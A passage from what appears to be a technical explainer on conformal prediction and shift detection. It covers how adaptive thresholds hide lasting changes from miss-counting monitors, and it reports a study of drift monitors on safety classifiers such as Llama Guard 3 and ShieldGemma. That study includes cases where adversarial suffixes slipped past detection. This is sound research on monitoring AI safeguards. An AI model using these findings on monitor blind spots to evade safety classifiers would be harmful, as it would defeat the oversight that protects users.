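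If scores are independent, have continuous distributions and come from models trained on separate data, the regret over T cases with N sudden changes is of order √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. This is provably the best worst-case order for any method that sets its threshold from past scores. With three changes in 10,000 cases, the average coverage error is about 2 points, ignoring constants and logarithms. For gradual drift, the regret is of order √T + V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V measures how much the score distribution moves in total.

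The constants in the proof set the restart threshold so high that, with a 90% target, even a complete failure of coverage couldn't trigger a restart in the first 9,840 cases. In practice, a user would need a much lower threshold.

The guarantee is stronger than the one for adaptive conformal inference because it applies to each point in time, but it requires independence, which the hospital's emergency forecasts don't satisfy. It still averages over patients, like any training-conditional guarantee.

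### How adaptation hides a lasting change

Adaptive conformal inference pushes the miss rate back towards 10%, which weakens any monitor that counts misses. The number of misses beyond the expected 10% always equals the fall in αₜ divided by γ (step 2 of the proof).

When group C grows to half of all patients, αₜ must fall from 0.1 to about 0.045 to restore 90% coverage. With γ = 0.005 and a fixed, large calibration set, the change therefore causes only about 11 extra misses in total, nearly all in the first few hundred cases. A fixed threshold would cause 8 extra misses in every 100 cases for as long as the change lasts. If a bettor starts with 1 unit when the drift begins and bets against the adaptive threshold using the bet that would be best against a fixed one, their wealth typically peaks at about 4 units and is then lost.

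The hospital can keep the signal by also recording whether the original threshold would have missed each outcome. This requires no extra data. A lasting fall in αₜ is another sign of change.

Han and colleagues found the same effect in models that adapt their forecasts. They shifted all outcomes in the last 40% of each test stream by a constant amount, one unit on a robust scale of the outcomes' spread. On the four streams other than weather, the adapter's average score over the first 96 steps after the shift was 1.6 to 5.5 times its earlier level. Over the following 96 steps, it was 0.2 to 1.2 times that level, because the adapter had learned the new offset. A monitor that received only every 96th score would get at most one high value.

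The frozen models couldn't learn the offset, so their scores stayed at 14 to 17 times the earlier level for at least 2,000 steps. Han and colleagues ran a restarting betting detector on every 96th score. Within 960 steps of the change, the detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen models' errors and in no runs on the adapter's errors. It also raised no alarms in that period on the same frozen models when there was no change.

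When the detector ran live on the frozen models' errors until the end of the test streams, it raised an alarm after the change in 43 of 45 runs, compared with 8 of 45 runs without a change. The median delay was 405 steps with immediate feedback and 501 with delayed feedback. The frozen models' errors are also dependent, so the detector has no proven average run length here.

An alarm of this kind shows that the world has changed since the frozen model was trained, but the adapted forecasts may still be good. The alarm also can't distinguish a real change from a period of corrupted outcomes, and the two require opposite responses. With delayed feedback, temporarily switching to the frozen model after an alarm reduced the typical error by 30% when the outcomes were corrupted, but doubled it when the change was real.

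### Monitoring safety classifiers

A monitor avoids the feedback problem if the model it tracks doesn't adapt. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests such a monitor on four classifiers that flag harmful requests to language models. Two are small models based on DeBERTa, and the other two are the language models Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). After an alarm, a separate component adjusts the prediction sets while the classifier stays the same.

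The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is found by comparing the share of scores below each value in the two samples and taking the largest difference. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams without a shift. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The 800 tests covered every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window sizes.

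The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 tests. Leong counts 86.8% as valid detections and excludes the rest because the alarm came before the shift or the monitor also raised an alarm on a matching stream with no shift. With a window of 100, the average delay was 40 prompts. The table gives the average delay for each combination across both window sizes.

| | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Singlish | Long contexts | Known jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes |
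|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

Paraphrasing was easy to detect from the small models' scores but hard to detect from the large models' scores, so the detection delay measured on one classifier is a poor predictor of the delay on another.

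These tests are easier than most real monitoring. The prompts changed abruptly from harmless to mostly harmful, so the monitor could detect the change even if the classifier handled the harmful prompts perfectly. In the long-context tests, a length limit cut off the harmful passage in two-thirds of the prompts, and the monitor was reacting largely to the harmless text around it. In a simulation where only some prompts were shifted, the monitor detected the change reliably only when the shifted share reached about 20%.

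The monitor also failed when an attack made harmful prompts look ordinary. On 22 prompts whose adversarial suffixes had fooled DeBERTa, it detected nothing in 38 of 40 tests based on DeBERTa's scores.

Leong also tried to restore coverage after a shift by reweighting the calibration cases. This failed for three of the four classifiers because a model trained to distinguish old prompts from new ones did so perfectly. Every calibration case received the same minimum weight of 0.1, so the reweighting had almost no effect. The effective number of calibration cases was 300 out of 300, which looks good but was a sign that the reweighting had failed.

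Compressing the classifiers' internal representations from thousands of numbers to 32 made the calibration and shifted prompts overlap again. For known jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% with Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% with ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. Leong did not repeat this for the other shifts. The theory behind reweighting doesn't explain the recovery. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the shifted ones counted as harmful, so reweighting the calibration prompts could not show how the classifiers score harmful ones.

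In the shift tests, the false-alarm rate on streams without a shift ranged from 2% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. These rates may be too low, because some of the same prompts were also used to set the threshold. A conformal test martingale with the same settings for every classifier had false-alarm rates of at most 1%, but it missed many more partial shifts in the large models' scores.

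More varied traffic caused far more false alarms. Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, and ran the monitor on DeBERTa's scores. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%.
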